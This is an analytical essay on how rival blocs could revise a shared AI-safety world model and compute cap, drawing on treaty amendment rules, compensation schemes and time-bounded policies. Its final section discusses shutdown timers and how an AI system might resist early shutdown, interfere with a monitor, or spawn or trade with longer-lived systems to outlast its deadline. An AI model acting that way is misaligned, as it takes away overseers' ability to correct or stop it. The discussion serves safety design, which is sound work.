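B's argument might support a limit that B doesn't want. If the purpose is to prevent dangerous systems, the most faithful rewrite would limit ability directly, so that no system becomes more capable than one trained with 100 units and never improved. At the top of the disputed range, B's 15 units of improvement count as 75 units of training, which puts its next system over the limit at 135, while at the bottom they count as 30, which keeps it within the limit at 90. B therefore has a reason to argue that later improvement achieves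 little, even though its case for the total limit depends on later improvement achieving a lot.

Software can't make this choice for the blocs. Kolly and Segerie suggest basing version control on two mathematical theories. Double-pushout rewriting replaces part of a structure while keeping the rest connected, and δ-lenses translate a change in one structure into a matching change in another. These methods could ensure that a rewritten specification fits the new model, but both versions of the cap fit it, so somebody still has to choose the translation rule.

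"Training run" still means something after the edit, so the old specification remains valid in the new model. If the software flags only specifications that no longer make sense, the training limit will stay in place by default, without anyone choosing it. The software should instead flag every specification whose terms appear in a changed equation. Each bloc could then propose a rewrite, and the software could search for cases where the proposals give different results. Such a search would help people find edge cases and hidden assumptions, which is one of the aims in Ammann's thesis. The blocs would then bargain openly over a system with 95 units of training and 20 of improvement, which is easier to understand than two formulas.

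### New certificates

After the rebase, the old certificates may prove the wrong claim. Suppose the blocs choose the total limit and the deployed policy approves any initial run of up to 100 units. The checker can then produce A's next system as a counterexample, so developers have to find a different policy.

Other certificates may still be valid under the new model. Checking them should be fast, since a simple program can do it. If a certificate fails, AI systems can search for another proof about the same policy. This can take much longer, and failing to find a proof doesn't show that the policy is unsafe. The blocs need a deadline after which they stop searching for a proof and look for another policy.

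Ammann wants the database to recheck only what an edit affects. How much work this saves depends on whether developers can build a safety proof for the whole system out of proofs about its parts. If they can, a new fact about training need not mean rechecking a proof about power supply. Dalrymple's thesis listed this among its open research questions in 2024, along with how to do version control when a model's types (the kinds of thing it can describe) change. Adding a missing concept changes the types. The planned tools may therefore work well for new numbers long before they work for new concepts.

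The blocs also have to check that a new certificate applies to the system they are running. Ammann points out that a party that didn't produce a proof needs good reason to trust that it applies to that system. Each bloc could compute a digital fingerprint of the deployed network and compare it with the one in the certificate.

### Narrowing and widening the credal set

Many revisions only change a range. Narrowing a range never breaks an existing certificate, because a proof that covers every distribution in a set also covers any subset of it. Widening a range adds distributions that the old proof may not cover.

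The grid's certificate covers cold-snap probabilities from 5% to 15%. Over that range, the network's worst-case blackout risk is 3.85 in 10,000, against a limit of 5 in 10,000. If new data narrow the range to 5–10%, the certificate still applies. If they widen it to 5–20%, the worst-case risk rises to 4.8 in 10,000, which is within the limit, but the developers need a new proof. If the range widens to 5–25%, the risk rises to 5.75 in 10,000 and exceeds the limit.

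However, a narrower set gives less protection. If the true chance of a cold snap is 12%, narrowing the range to 5–10% means the guarantee no longer covers the real situation.

Narrowing can also change the bargain by letting new policies pass. Suppose a cheaper network keeps fewer generators in reserve and has a blackout risk of 40 in 10,000 in a month with a cold snap and 1 in 10,000 in a month without. Its overall risk is 6.85 in 10,000 if the chance of a cold snap is 15%, which fails, but 4.9 if the chance is 10%, which passes, so the solver may now select it. In the compute-cap case, halving the maximum chance of a dangerous result from 1% to 0.5% per run would raise the number of runs the blocs can prove acceptable from 22 to 44 a year. A would probably get most of the extra runs because it has larger data centres.

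Widening a range can change the bargain even when the current policy still passes. Suppose the solver values every option by its worst case, and country B's grid copes badly with cold weather. A wider range that includes colder weather then lowers what B would get without a deal, say from 20 units to 10. If there are 100 units to divide and A would still get 20 without a deal, Nash's rule now gives A 55 and B 45 instead of 50 each.

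### Three classes of revision

The blocs can't negotiate every patch, and the size of an edit is a poor guide to its importance. They could instead sort revisions by what happens when the checker and the solver run again:

| Class | Certificates | Policy the solver chooses | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routine revision | All still valid | Unchanged | A better estimate of a quantity that affects neither the proofs nor the payoffs |
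| Proof revision | At least one needs replacing | Unchanged | A cold-snap range of 5–20% when the same network remains the best choice |
| Policy revision | May or may not be valid | Changed | A dangerous-result limit of 0.5% that makes 44 runs a year possible |

A coalition could use a different voting rule for each class of revision. To classify a revision, the blocs have to check the chosen policy before the certificates, because a revision can leave every proof intact and still change who gets what. If they sorted revisions by certificates alone, they would treat the increase to 44 runs as routine.

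The solver also needs new candidate policies. If it chooses only among policies that developers trained on the old model, it can't select the cheaper grid network, and the revision will appear to change nothing. But training new policies for every patch would be expensive. A reasonable compromise is to train them on a fixed schedule and whenever either bloc asks.

A smaller problem is that the solver may return a lottery between policies, so a second draw can pick a different policy even when the model hasn't changed in any important way. The blocs should therefore compare the lotteries rather than the policies drawn from them.

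### Small patches that add up

Suppose the solver scores the old cap 50 points above a lower one, and each patch in a series reduces that lead by one point. The first 50 patches are routine. The 51st puts the lower cap ahead, so it alone counts as a policy revision, and A has to fight over a trivial correction after accepting all the others.

B can bring this about without falsifying anything, by studying the questions whose answers it expects to favour a lower cap. The order of work matters too. Kolly and Segerie describe an agenda-setting system that would recommend which phenomenon to model next, and whoever configures it can influence which corrections arrive first.

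The blocs can make this visible by publishing the solver's margin after every patch. They should compare each new version with the one they last bargained over as well as with the version before it. If the margin has fallen from 50 to 25, they could review all the patches together while the old cap is still ahead, when both blocs know less about who will eventually lose than they would later.

### Too much to review

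At 1,000 patches a day and half an hour per patch, each bloc needs about 63 full-time reviewers, which a government could afford. At 100,000 patches a day, it needs more than 6,000, all with the right expertise. Kolly and Segerie expected people to check the model line by line. But they also reported Vanessa Kosoy's claim that only three people fully understood the theory behind davidad's credal sets, which she works on. One question under davidad's post points out that people evaluate formal statements badly even when the statements are only a few hundred lines long.

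Small patches help with this problem but don't remove it. An expert on chips and an expert on training can each understand the patch in their own field without either noticing what the two patches imply together.

Ammann proposes letting machines check the proofs so that people can concentrate on specifications and assumptions. This should work well for software, where a long program may have a much shorter specification. It saves people less work here because the whole world model is an assumption. A proof checker can confirm that a policy is safe if later improvement adds at most five units per unit spent, but people still have to decide whether five is the right limit.

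Ink & Switch's *Changing the frame* argues that ordinary programming languages and spreadsheets put few constraints on the models people build in them, so groups rely on disciplined human procedures to change those models safely. Language models disrupt this arrangement. A modelling language with built-in units and types would reject some errors before anyone had to read them, leaving reviewers more time for the choices that affect the bargain.

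### Dependence on AI modellers

The coalition will probably need AI assistants to write most patches, and the same assistants may propose the rebased specifications. If an assistant presents the training limit as the natural translation of the old cap, it has made a bargaining choice, possibly without anyone noticing. The blocs are more likely to notice if they can compare rewrites from each side's own system.

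Ammann's programme assumes that AI can help greatly with formal methods even if nobody trusts it blindly. She adds that how much it can help still depends on how reliable and well aligned the systems are. The proof checker will accept a misleading definition if it is consistent.

If only A's AI system can edit the model competently, A can also stall a correction by withdrawing the system, whatever the voting rules are. ARIA requires open licences for the programme's tools, partly so that many parties can verify claims about each other's AI systems. Such licences would keep the modelling language and the checker available to B, but they wouldn't give B a capable modeller. The blocs could test for this dependence by regularly having B's system write a real patch, redo the affected proofs and rebase the specifications without help from A's.

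## Who approves a revision and who is compensated

A correct patch with fresh proofs takes effect only once the parties accept it. In davidad's review process, the parties read the reports on the proposed policy and the status quo, then decide by weighted majority vote or by another rule that a weighted majority prefers.

When a revision is proposed, it is hard to write a neutral report on the status quo. In the compute-cap case, the status quo could be the old cap or, after an alarm, the backup policy, and A's vote may depend on which one the report uses.

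The weights are a bigger problem. With two blocs, a weighted majority vote never forces a compromise. If one bloc has 60% of the weight, it decides alone, and if each has half, either can block a revision. With more parties, a small weight can have no effect. In the Council of the European Economic Community in 1958, France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A qualified majority required 12 of the 17 votes. Because that threshold and every other country's weight were even, Luxembourg's single vote could never change the result.

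Letting a weighted majority pick a different rule doesn't solve this, since the parties with the most weight then decide how much protection the others get. It seems better for every party to agree on the approval rule at signing, before anyone knows which corrections will come.

### What ARIA asked for and got

ARIA has funded research on how groups should make such decisions. An early call, *Safeguarded AI TA1.1 Theory Call for proposals* (2024), said that specifications should come from deliberation among many stakeholders, who could keep adjusting them as needs change. In October 2024 ARIA offered £3.4 million for work on the social side of the programme. It wanted tools for deliberating about specifications and acceptable risks, bargaining solutions for "irreconcilable differences", and decision procedures that organisations could write into their bylaws.

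ARIA chose six teams, whose subjects range from law-following AI to the governance of research organisations. Markus Brill's team is the closest to the approval question and works on combining different people's safety preferences. ARIA had planned another call on evaluating the effects on society, worth £1 million, for around late 2026, but in early December 2026 the programme's only open call on ARIA's website was for cybersecurity.

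*Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, by Brill's team (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026), bears directly on revisions. It examines which options a group should consent to when its members disagree. Each member ranks the options and marks the ones it accepts. The simplest rule approves an option if a set share of members accept it, such as 40% or 90%. Dong and colleagues prove that only rules of this kind judge each option independently of the others while also treating members alike and never penalising an option for gaining acceptance. But these rules count only how many members accept an option, so scattered members who mildly dislike it count the same as an equally large, united minority that it would ruin.

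One approach to protecting minorities adapts a rule that the economist Hervé Moulin proposed in 1981. In a coalition of n parties, a group of s parties can block an option if all of them reject it and all prefer more than a share 1 − s/n of the available options to it. A larger group can therefore block more options, but only from the bottom of its members' shared ranking.

Suppose A and B consider every whole-number cap from 1 to 100 units. A prefers higher caps and B prefers lower ones. Each bloc is half of the coalition, so it can block any cap if it prefers more than 50 others. A blocks caps 1 to 49 and B blocks 52 to 100, which leaves 50 and 51. Under unanimity, A could have blocked every change and kept the old cap of 100. Under this rule, the old cap has no special protection, so A cannot demand compensation for giving it up.

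This result depends heavily on the list of options. If B adds 100 slightly different versions of the caps below 50, the midpoint of the list moves down and so does the outcome. The blocs would have to fix the list before the dispute. The rule also uses only rankings, so a bloc that would lose 5 has the same power as one that would lose 500.

Dong and colleagues favour a variant between Moulin's rule and a majority threshold, in which a minority has less power to block an option that many others accept. They also treat consent as a first filter before the final choice. This would suit a coalition, which could filter candidate policies this way and let the bargaining solver choose among the rest.

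For a single number like a cap, the median is a simpler choice. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) suggests median-based rules for numerical thresholds because they limit the effect of outliers and strategic voting. If five parties ask for caps of 40, 60, 70, 90 and 100, the median is 70. The party that asked for 40 can't lower the median by asking for 0 instead, though doing so would lower the average from 72 to 64.

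Two blocs have no middle vote, so they would need a third number. If they use the old cap, the cap changes only as far as both blocs want. If they use an estimate from a neutral technical body, that body sets the cap whenever its estimate falls between the two blocs' votes.

### Four approval rules

Most agreements use something less elaborate, and the usual rules differ mainly in who can hold up a change.

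Unanimity gives every party a veto. A uses its veto to collect 12.5 in compensation for a loss of 5. A weak party should like this rule, since its veto can block a change just as a superpower's can. But hold-up gets worse as membership grows. If ten countries can each block a change worth 15 in total, their demands can easily add up to more than 15.

Under a qualified majority, no single party can block a revision. Suppose ten smaller countries join A and B, none of them cares about the cap, and a revision needs eight of the 12 votes. A needs four of the ten to stop it and would pay up to 5 in total to avoid its loss. B needs seven to pass it and would pay up to 20. B can outbid A, so the revision probably passes. But the money goes to the countries that sell their votes, and A still loses 5. A weak country would join if it expected to be paid for its vote, but not if it expected to be in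 A's position.

A coalition can also count silence as consent, so that a revision takes effect unless enough parties object by a deadline. This prevents delay by parties that don't care, but A cares and will object on time. If A's objection alone can block the revision, the rule amounts to unanimity with a deadline. Weak parties may miss something important because they have fewer people to read the patches.

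The last option is a majority vote with a right to opt out. Nobody can block the revision, and almost anyone would join on these terms. But if A opts out of the lower cap, it continues the dangerous training runs, and B gets little of the 20 it expected. Opt-outs work when each party's compliance mainly benefits itself, but here A's compliance mainly benefits B.

| Rule | Who can hold up a revision | Would a weak party join? | A's position in the compute-cap case |
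| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unanimity | Any party | Yes | Collects 12.5 or blocks |
| Qualified majority | A large enough minority | Only with some protection | Probably loses 5 |
| Silence as consent | Parties that object in time | Yes, if it can keep up with proposals | Objects, and may or may not block |
| Majority with opt-out | Nobody | Yes | Keeps the old cap |

### New numbers and new substances in the ozone treaty

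Treaties with technical annexes have used all of these rules. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, has one procedure for changing numbers and another for adding substances. This makes it a close match for a world model, whose parties will change ranges often and add concepts more rarely.

An adjustment tightens the limits on a substance that the treaty already covers. Members must receive the proposal six months before they meet. They try to reach consensus and, as a last resort, can adopt it by a two-thirds majority. An adopted adjustment binds every member, including those that voted against it. It normally takes effect six months after official notice, and no parliament has to ratify it. In September 2007 the members used this procedure to bring forward the phase-out of HCFCs, a family of refrigerants, by ten years, and the change took effect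 in May 2008.

Adding a substance to the Montreal Protocol requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. In 2009 several countries proposed limits on HFCs, which industry had adopted as substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals. HFCs warm the climate but do not deplete the ozone layer, so India, China and others argued that they belonged under the climate treaties. The members adopted the Kigali Amendment in October 2016, and it took effect in January 2019. The US Senate consented to ratification only in September 2022, by 69 votes to 27.

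The members have adopted all their adjustments by consensus, so the two-thirds rule has mattered mainly because the threat of a vote gives a country that expects to lose good reason to compromise.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol also changed the voting rule to bring in weaker countries. In 1987 a two-thirds majority had to include countries responsible for at least half of the members' total consumption of the controlled substances, which favoured rich industrial states. An amendment agreed in London in 1990 instead requires a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others within the two-thirds, so either group can block a decision. The London meeting also set up the Multilateral Fund, which pays the agreed extra costs that developing countries incur by complying. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after both had pressed for such funding. The fund was only part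 of the reason they joined, because the treaty also restricts trade with non-members.

A coalition should be careful about copying the distinction between numbers and substances, because changing one number can change the chosen policy. The easier procedure would suit revisions that leave that policy unchanged, whether they add a concept or change a number.

### When silence counts as consent

Governments that regulate shipping found that inattention caused much of the delay in amending their rules. Under the 1960 version of the Safety of Life at Sea Convention, an amendment took effect only after two-thirds of the members had formally accepted it. None of the amendments that governments adopted between 1966 and 1973 reached that threshold.

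The 1974 version made acceptance the default. Two-thirds of the members present and voting at the International Maritime Organization (IMO) must adopt a technical amendment. It then counts as accepted after a set period, normally two years and at least one, unless objections come from more than a third of the members or from members with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. A member that objects does not have to apply the amendment, even if it takes effect for the others.

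The IMO uses a similar procedure for pollution. In July 2011 members adopted energy-efficiency rules for new ships by 49 votes to 5, with China, Brazil and Saudi Arabia among the opponents. Five countries were far too few to block the rules, which took effect in January 2013 without needing approval from dozens of parliaments.

The tonnage test protects countries with a lot to lose, and an AI coalition might be tempted to weight objections by computing power in the same way. In the compute-cap case, this could let A block every revision alone.

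Tacit acceptance also doesn't protect the vote to adopt a revision. A strong party that can't block a revision after adoption has more reason to pressure the others before the vote. In October 2025, IMO members met to adopt a charge on greenhouse gas emissions from ships. The United States threatened supporters with visa restrictions and port fees, and members voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year.

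The Chemical Weapons Convention has schedules of chemicals that members must declare and open to inspection. If the 41-member Executive Council recommends a technical change, such as a revision to these schedules, the change is approved unless a member objects within 90 days. An objection sends the proposal to the conference of all members, which can adopt it by a two-thirds majority if it can't reach consensus, so one member can delay a change but can't block it alone.

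Members first used this procedure to add chemicals in 2019, 22 years after the convention took effect. In March 2018 somebody had poisoned a former Russian spy and his daughter in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok, a type of nerve agent not listed in the schedules. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of these chemicals, and the council recommended this in January 2019. Russia, which denied Britain's accusation that it was behind the attack, made a rival proposal that the council did not recommend. After an objection, the Western proposal went to the conference, which approved it and a revised Russian proposal by consensus on 27 November 2019. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020.

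This is encouraging, because countries that accused each other of lying about a nerve agent still agreed on a technical list. But these chemicals have almost no commercial use, so members gave up very little by updating the list. Members also approved both proposals on the same day, which looks like a trade. The blocs could similarly pair a revision that hurts A with one that hurts B, if they have a suitable pair.

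### When losers can opt out

The International Whaling Commission had to make a much more costly change. Under its 1946 convention, members can change catch limits by a three-quarters majority. A member that objects within 90 days is exempt from the change, and its objection gives the others extra time to object too.

In July 1982 the International Whaling Commission adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling by 25 votes to 7, with 5 abstentions. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected. Peru soon withdrew its objection. Japan withdrew its objection later, after the United States threatened its access to American fishing grounds, but kept catching whales under scientific research permits. Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993 under its objection. Iceland left the commission in 1992 and rejoined in 2002 with a reservation to the moratorium. Japan left in 2019 and resumed commercial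 whaling.

The moratorium ended most commercial whaling even though countries could opt out. The opt-out let the majority act without the consent of the countries that would lose most, which are largely the ones that kept whaling. Those few countries can't wipe out whales that the others have stopped hunting, at least not quickly. But one bloc outside a compute cap may be enough to cause the disaster the cap is meant to prevent.

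The extra time for further objections is worth copying. If A opted out of the lower cap, B might not want to be bound by it either, and the extra time would let B reconsider, though both blocs might then leave.

### Who may change a compute threshold

The EU AI Act already includes a threshold that can be revised. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and gives the developer extra duties. The European Commission can change the number by a delegated act, which does not need full approval by Parliament (*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, 2025). Parliament or the Council of member governments can stop the change by objecting within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. An objection requires a majority of all members in Parliament or a qualified majority in the Council, so no single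 government can block the change.

Fast revision is useful because a fixed compute threshold becomes outdated as technology improves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the threshold is static while the computing power used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months. At that rate, it grows sixteenfold in two years. Better algorithms also let developers reach the same abilities with less computing power.

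Rival blocs would find it hard to copy this procedure. The EU's members already share a parliament and a court, and crossing the threshold leads to extra duties rather than a ban. Rivals would also start with wider disagreement about where to set a threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements or ways to verify them, and only four specify thresholds. The training limits in those four range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, a factor of a thousand.

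*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes the strictest limit, a ban on training runs above 10^24 operations, which some existing models already exceed. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues expect to revise that number. Under their draft treaty, a technical body proposes changes to an Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China and acts by consensus. If waiting would create a security risk, the technical body's director-general can change a threshold immediately, but the change lasts only 30 days unless the council approves it, and any council member can veto it.

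Suppose A and B are the two council members. When the new evidence arrives, the director-general can lower the cap the same day, far faster than under any of the treaties above. A month later the old cap returns unless A agrees, so A can still demand its 12.5. The draft also gives each member a general veto over the technical body's decisions, and A and B could disagree about whether A can use it to cancel the emergency change before the month is up.

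But B also has a veto under the draft. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. B's inspector could therefore refuse A's runs in that range until A accepted the lower cap. A could do the same to B, but A has more runs to lose. These vetoes might cancel out much of A's hold-up power, or they might stop most training in both blocs.

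Scher and colleagues argue that the agreement will be more flexible if few parties have to approve changes. Other countries would follow rules they could not vote on, but Scher and colleagues expect most of them to join for security and access to AI, with economic sanctions as a last resort. The ozone treaty suggests that weaker countries may hold out for more than these benefits if their cooperation matters.

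*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes special chips that would need an operating licence and would let each group of states disable much of the others' AI computing power. States would seldom use this veto, which is meant to give those that lag behind the leverage to make the leaders slow down or share technology. The design deliberately gives weaker states hold-up power, which the leaders would have to accept before anyone installed the chips.

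The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a different arrangement called Plan A. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the United States and China would set a ceiling on AI abilities and raise it for both countries at the same time and rate. Other countries would have almost no vote, but would get data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth. Raising the ceiling together means the two leaders don't have to bargain over who goes first. But it doesn't give them equal gains, and lowering the ceiling after bad news could hurt one much more than the other, as in the compute-cap case.

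Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, expects a looser arrangement than a treaty that governments sign and then implement. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he compares it to the Second World War, when American and Soviet officials coordinated constantly despite their distrust. Constant coordination would probably make small corrections easy. It seems less effective for corrections that require a government to give something up, since officials who talk every day can still refuse.

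Kokotajlo also wants the parties to destroy any data centres built under the deal if it collapses, mainly to stop a renewed race from going even faster than the old one. This would also help with revisions, because otherwise the bloc that built the most during the agreement would have the least to fear from a breakdown and could demand more every time the model changed. By the plan's own estimate, it or something like it has only a 5–20% chance of happening.

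### A payment fixed in advance

When a new limit would hurt some countries, the ozone treaty's members paid them, and the whaling commission let them opt out. In the compute-cap case, B could pay A to accept the lower cap, and both blocs would agree on the amount when they sign. In return, A would give up its veto over this kind of revision.

The revision costs A 5 and gives B 20, and finding the evidence costs B 10.

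| Payment from B to A | A's gain | B's gain before search costs | B's gain after searching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −5 | +20 | +10 |
| 5 | 0 | +15 | +5 |
| 6 | +1 | +14 | +4 |
| 12.5 (bargained afterwards) | +7.5 | +7.5 | −2.5 |

With a payment of 5, B finds it worthwhile to search and A loses nothing by the result. But A gains nothing by reporting evidence it finds first, and reporting may be embarrassing or reveal secrets. A payment slightly above 5, such as 6, gives A a reason to disclose.

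The table assumes that B's search will succeed. If it succeeds only with probability p, B searches when p × (20 − t) is more than 10, where t is the payment. With no payment, B searches when p is above 50%. With a payment of 5, it searches when p is above 67%. The revision is worth 15 to the two blocs together, so searching is worthwhile for them when 15p is more than 10, which is also when p is above 67%. A payment equal to A's loss therefore leads B to search exactly when the search is worthwhile for the two blocs together.

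A payment of 6 raises the threshold to 71%, which discourages a few useful searches. The blocs could avoid this by paying 5 to A for any such revision, plus 1 if A reports the evidence first. The bonus should stay small because it also gives A a reason to report weak evidence. Whoever settles disputes over evidence would still have to check A's report.

A also has to believe that B will pay. If A could go back to the old cap whenever a payment was late, both blocs would be in danger until B paid. It would be safer for B to deposit the money with a third party at signing.

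### Measuring the loss

All of this depends on knowing that A's loss is 5, but only A knows its own plans well. If the blocs pay whatever loss A reports, A will overstate it. Once the evidence is public, B would rather pay 19 than keep a cap it knows is dangerous, so A can claim almost four times its real loss. B will foresee this, and if it expects to pay more than 10, it won't search at all.

Fixing the sum in advance stops A from inflating its claim later, but the blocs may fix the wrong sum. If they settle on 6 and A's loss turns out to be 8, A hides the evidence. If the loss is only 2, A gains 4 and will want the cap lowered even when the evidence is poor.

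Some good revisions will probably fail under any rule that lets both blocs refuse. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, and either might value the good more, no voluntary scheme can guarantee every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. A revision with a payment is a trade in which A sells its consent to B, so the result applies if each bloc knows only its own gain or loss and A's loss might exceed B's gain.

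If compensation were instead paid for something inspectors can count, such as each planned training run that the lower cap rules out, A could inflate its plans. Something like this happened under the Kyoto Protocol, which let chemical factories earn carbon credits for destroying HFC-23, a waste gas from making a refrigerant. Michael Wara calculated in 2007 that the factories could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from selling the refrigerant, which gave them a strong reason to keep producing the waste.

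Full compensation can encourage waste even when A is honest about its plans. Lawrence Blume, Daniel Rubinfeld and Perry Shapiro showed in 1984 that landowners who expect full compensation if the government takes their land will build too much on it. Similarly, A might build data centres for training runs that it expects the coalition to ban. A fixed sum avoids this, because A gets no more for building more. The Multilateral Fund instead reviews projects one at a time and pays only the costs that its committee accepts. This requires auditors to see the details of A's projects, which A might refuse to show to a rival.

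The blocs could also make overstatement expensive by treating compensation as insurance. Suppose both think there is a 10% chance each year that the cap will have to come down. Each year A declares its loss and pays a tenth of that figure into a fund, which pays out the full declared amount if the revision happens. Declaring 15 instead of 5 raises A's yearly payment from 0.5 to 1.5, which equals the rise in its expected payout, so on average A gains nothing by exaggerating.

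The scheme fails if A already has the evidence. A can then declare 15, pay 1.5, reveal what it knows and collect 15. Counting a higher declaration only after a year or two would help. But A could wait that long to reveal the evidence, and both blocs would meanwhile be training under a cap that A knows is too high.

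## Time limits on policies and what happens when they expire

Setting an expiry date on the policy behind a cap helps protect against a bad cap staying in force for years. A time-bounded policy stops acting at a set time unless the parties deploy a new one, so an old cap can't continue just because nobody raised the matter. davidad proposes such a limit in *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023) as a replacement for a shutdown button. People could then change course periodically, as long as the policy's safety limits keep most of them physically and mentally able to do so.

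### How a shutdown timer works

A system that learns from reward has a reason to keep people away from its shutdown button, because shutdown ends the reward. If developers reward shutdown instead, the system has a reason to get somebody to press the button. A deadline creates neither incentive, because it arrives whatever the system does.

To build a timer, developers make the reward depend on time. The system earns reward for its task until the deadline. After that, in Kolly and Segerie's description, the reward turns negative if the system hasn't stopped and moved gracefully into a shutdown state. For a grid controller, a graceful shutdown might mean first handing every generator back to its local operator. The parties then review the results and negotiate what to deploy next.

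davidad has worked out how large the penalty needs to be. If the task lasts τ steps and each step earns between R_min and R_max, the penalty for still running at the deadline is

C × τ × (R_max − R_min),

where C is a number above 1 that the developers choose. Under the best policy, the chance of still running is then at most 1/C, provided that some available policy shuts down for certain.

Suppose a robot has 10 minutes to fold laundry and can earn between 0 and 1 point a minute. With C at 100, the penalty for still running at the deadline is 1,000 points. A policy with a 2% chance of still running then has an expected penalty of 20 points, and it can earn at most 10 by folding. A robot that folded nothing and switched itself off would do better, so this policy can't be the best one.

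Developers can't make C as large as they like. Suppose the robot sees a one-in-a-million chance that its shutdown will fail without anyone noticing. If C is 100, this risk lowers its score by 0.001 points on average, which is hardly worth any effort to prevent. If C is a million, the average loss is 10 points, as much as the whole task is worth, and the robot has a reason to take drastic steps to make sure it stays off.

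The proof covers only the best possible policy, which training rarely finds. A network could learn to pursue its task without limit, stopping on time only in situations that resemble its training. The blocs therefore shouldn't rely on the reward alone. They could require the certificate to prove that the policy stops, and run the policy on chips whose operating licence ends on the day the policy is due to stop.

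The penalty also applies only to the system itself. It doesn't stop the system from building a second system that keeps running, or from accepting help now from a longer-lived system in return for favours that benefit that system later. davidad accepts that the timer doesn't prevent such trades.

It also doesn't make a system accept an early shutdown. In davidad's example, a robot with 10 minutes to run could spend two of them protecting itself from interference. This would be worthwhile if it otherwise faced more than a 20% chance of someone switching it off early. This is a problem for the monitor described earlier, because an alarm that hands control to the backup policy is an early shutdown. A policy with four years of reward ahead of it has much more to lose from an alarm than one with a week, and more time to interfere with the monitor.

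Nobody seems to have tested any of this directly. In 2023 Kolly and Segerie listed experiments with time-bounded training among the projects that researchers could start early. Training with a fixed end is routine. Game-playing programs, for example, learn from games that finish. But we don't yet know whether a capable system trained this way would ignore everything after its deadline. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2025) studies a related method, training agents to have preferences only between courses of action of the same length. Such an agent shouldn't care when it stops. A timer gives an agent a strong preference for stopping by a certain date, so success with one method wouldn't show that the other works.

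### Decades, a week or a minute

The proposed time limits for the top-level policy differ by a factor of about a thousand. davidad's original post allowed it several decades, but in an online discussion he mentioned a scale of days. Kolly and Segerie give it about a week, and give the narrow agents that carry out its tasks a minute.

These figures differ partly because they are based on different considerations. The decades come from weighing the harm of being stuck with one arrangement against the time researchers might need to solve a more ambitious form of AI alignment. The week depends more on how long anyone should trust an incomplete specification. Kolly and Segerie report that davidad was optimistic about finding limits that would keep people safe for a few weeks, but they warn that relying on a partial solution for decades could be risky.

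A thousand weekly policies in a row could cover 20 years, which would satisfy both concerns if renewal took little work. But in their account, people restart everything if the results are unsatisfactory, which could mean new modelling, training and checks. They also thought that carrying out the plan once would require the major AI companies to stop building larger models for at least a year, so nobody could repeat it every week.

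The proofs give stronger guarantees for policies with short terms. In his 2024 thesis, Dalrymple asked for safety guarantees with a finite horizon, meaning that each proof covers only a stated period. With the earlier example's one-in-a-million chance of error each hour, the guarantee holds with a probability of at least 99.98% over a week, but only 84% over 20 years.

A policy that has only a week to act is safer partly because it can achieve less, which also makes it less useful. davidad argues that any combination of abilities and time that is enough to save the world is also enough to take control of it.

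Ammann's 2026 thesis sets no time limit on deployed policies. This makes sense for the programme's current applications, because an organisation that owns its software can replace it at any time. An expiry date is more useful to rivals who need each other's consent to replace theirs.

### Choosing a term

Suppose a full renegotiation costs the two blocs K in staff time and delay. Errors in the model arrive at a rate of r a year, and each costs the blocs L a year until the next renewal, when they correct it. With a term of T years, renegotiation costs K/T a year. An error that arrives at a random moment waits half a term on average, so errors cost rLT/2 a year. The total yearly cost is

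K/T + rLT/2,

which is lowest when T is the square root of 2K/(rL).

In an invented example with K = 20, r = 0.5 (one error every two years) and L = 5, the best term is √(40/2.5) = 4 years.

| Term | Renegotiation, per year | Errors, per year | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 week | 1,040 | 0.02 | 1,040 |
| 1 year | 20 | 1.25 | 21.25 |
| 2 years | 10 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 4 years | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 8 years | 2.5 | 10 | 12.5 |
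| 20 years | 1 | 25 | 26 |

The blocs don't need precise figures, since any term between two and eight years costs at most a quarter more than the best one. The best term also changes proportionally less than the error rate. If faster AI progress quadrupled the error rate to two a year, the best term would fall from four years to two, although the yearly cost would double to 20.

The blocs may still want terms of different lengths. Suppose they split the burden of renegotiating equally, but an error causes a loss of 4 a year for B and only 1 for A. The best term is then about 3.2 years for B and about 6.3 for A. In the compute-cap case, A does better under the uncorrected model, so it would ask for the longest term it could get.

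This calculation assumes that harm builds up steadily. But an error that permits one catastrophic training run could do all its damage in a day, and no realistic time limit would be short enough to help. Protection against such errors has to come from the monitor and a wide enough credal set.

### Renewal without negotiation

With these figures, a weekly term would be the best choice only if renewal cost about 0.0005, roughly 1/40,000 of the cost of a full renegotiation. Only software could renew a policy at that cost. The blocs could therefore use both a one-week technical term that renews automatically and a political term of about four years that ends in renegotiation.

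At the end of each week, the software would redeploy the same policy if the monitor had raised no alarm, the certificate was still valid under the current model, and the network's fingerprint matched the one in the certificate. If any check failed, the backup policy would take over. The blocs would bargain over the policy again only at the end of the political term, or when a revision changed which policy the solver chose.

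In davidad's version, human operators decide each time whether to redeploy a top-level agent, and only the narrow agents renew automatically. Weekly human review is sensible, but if redeployment needs both blocs' consent, either bloc can veto it every week, and A could demand its 12.5 in any of those weeks. It would be safer to let people stop a renewal only on grounds the blocs have listed in advance, such as evidence of tampering.

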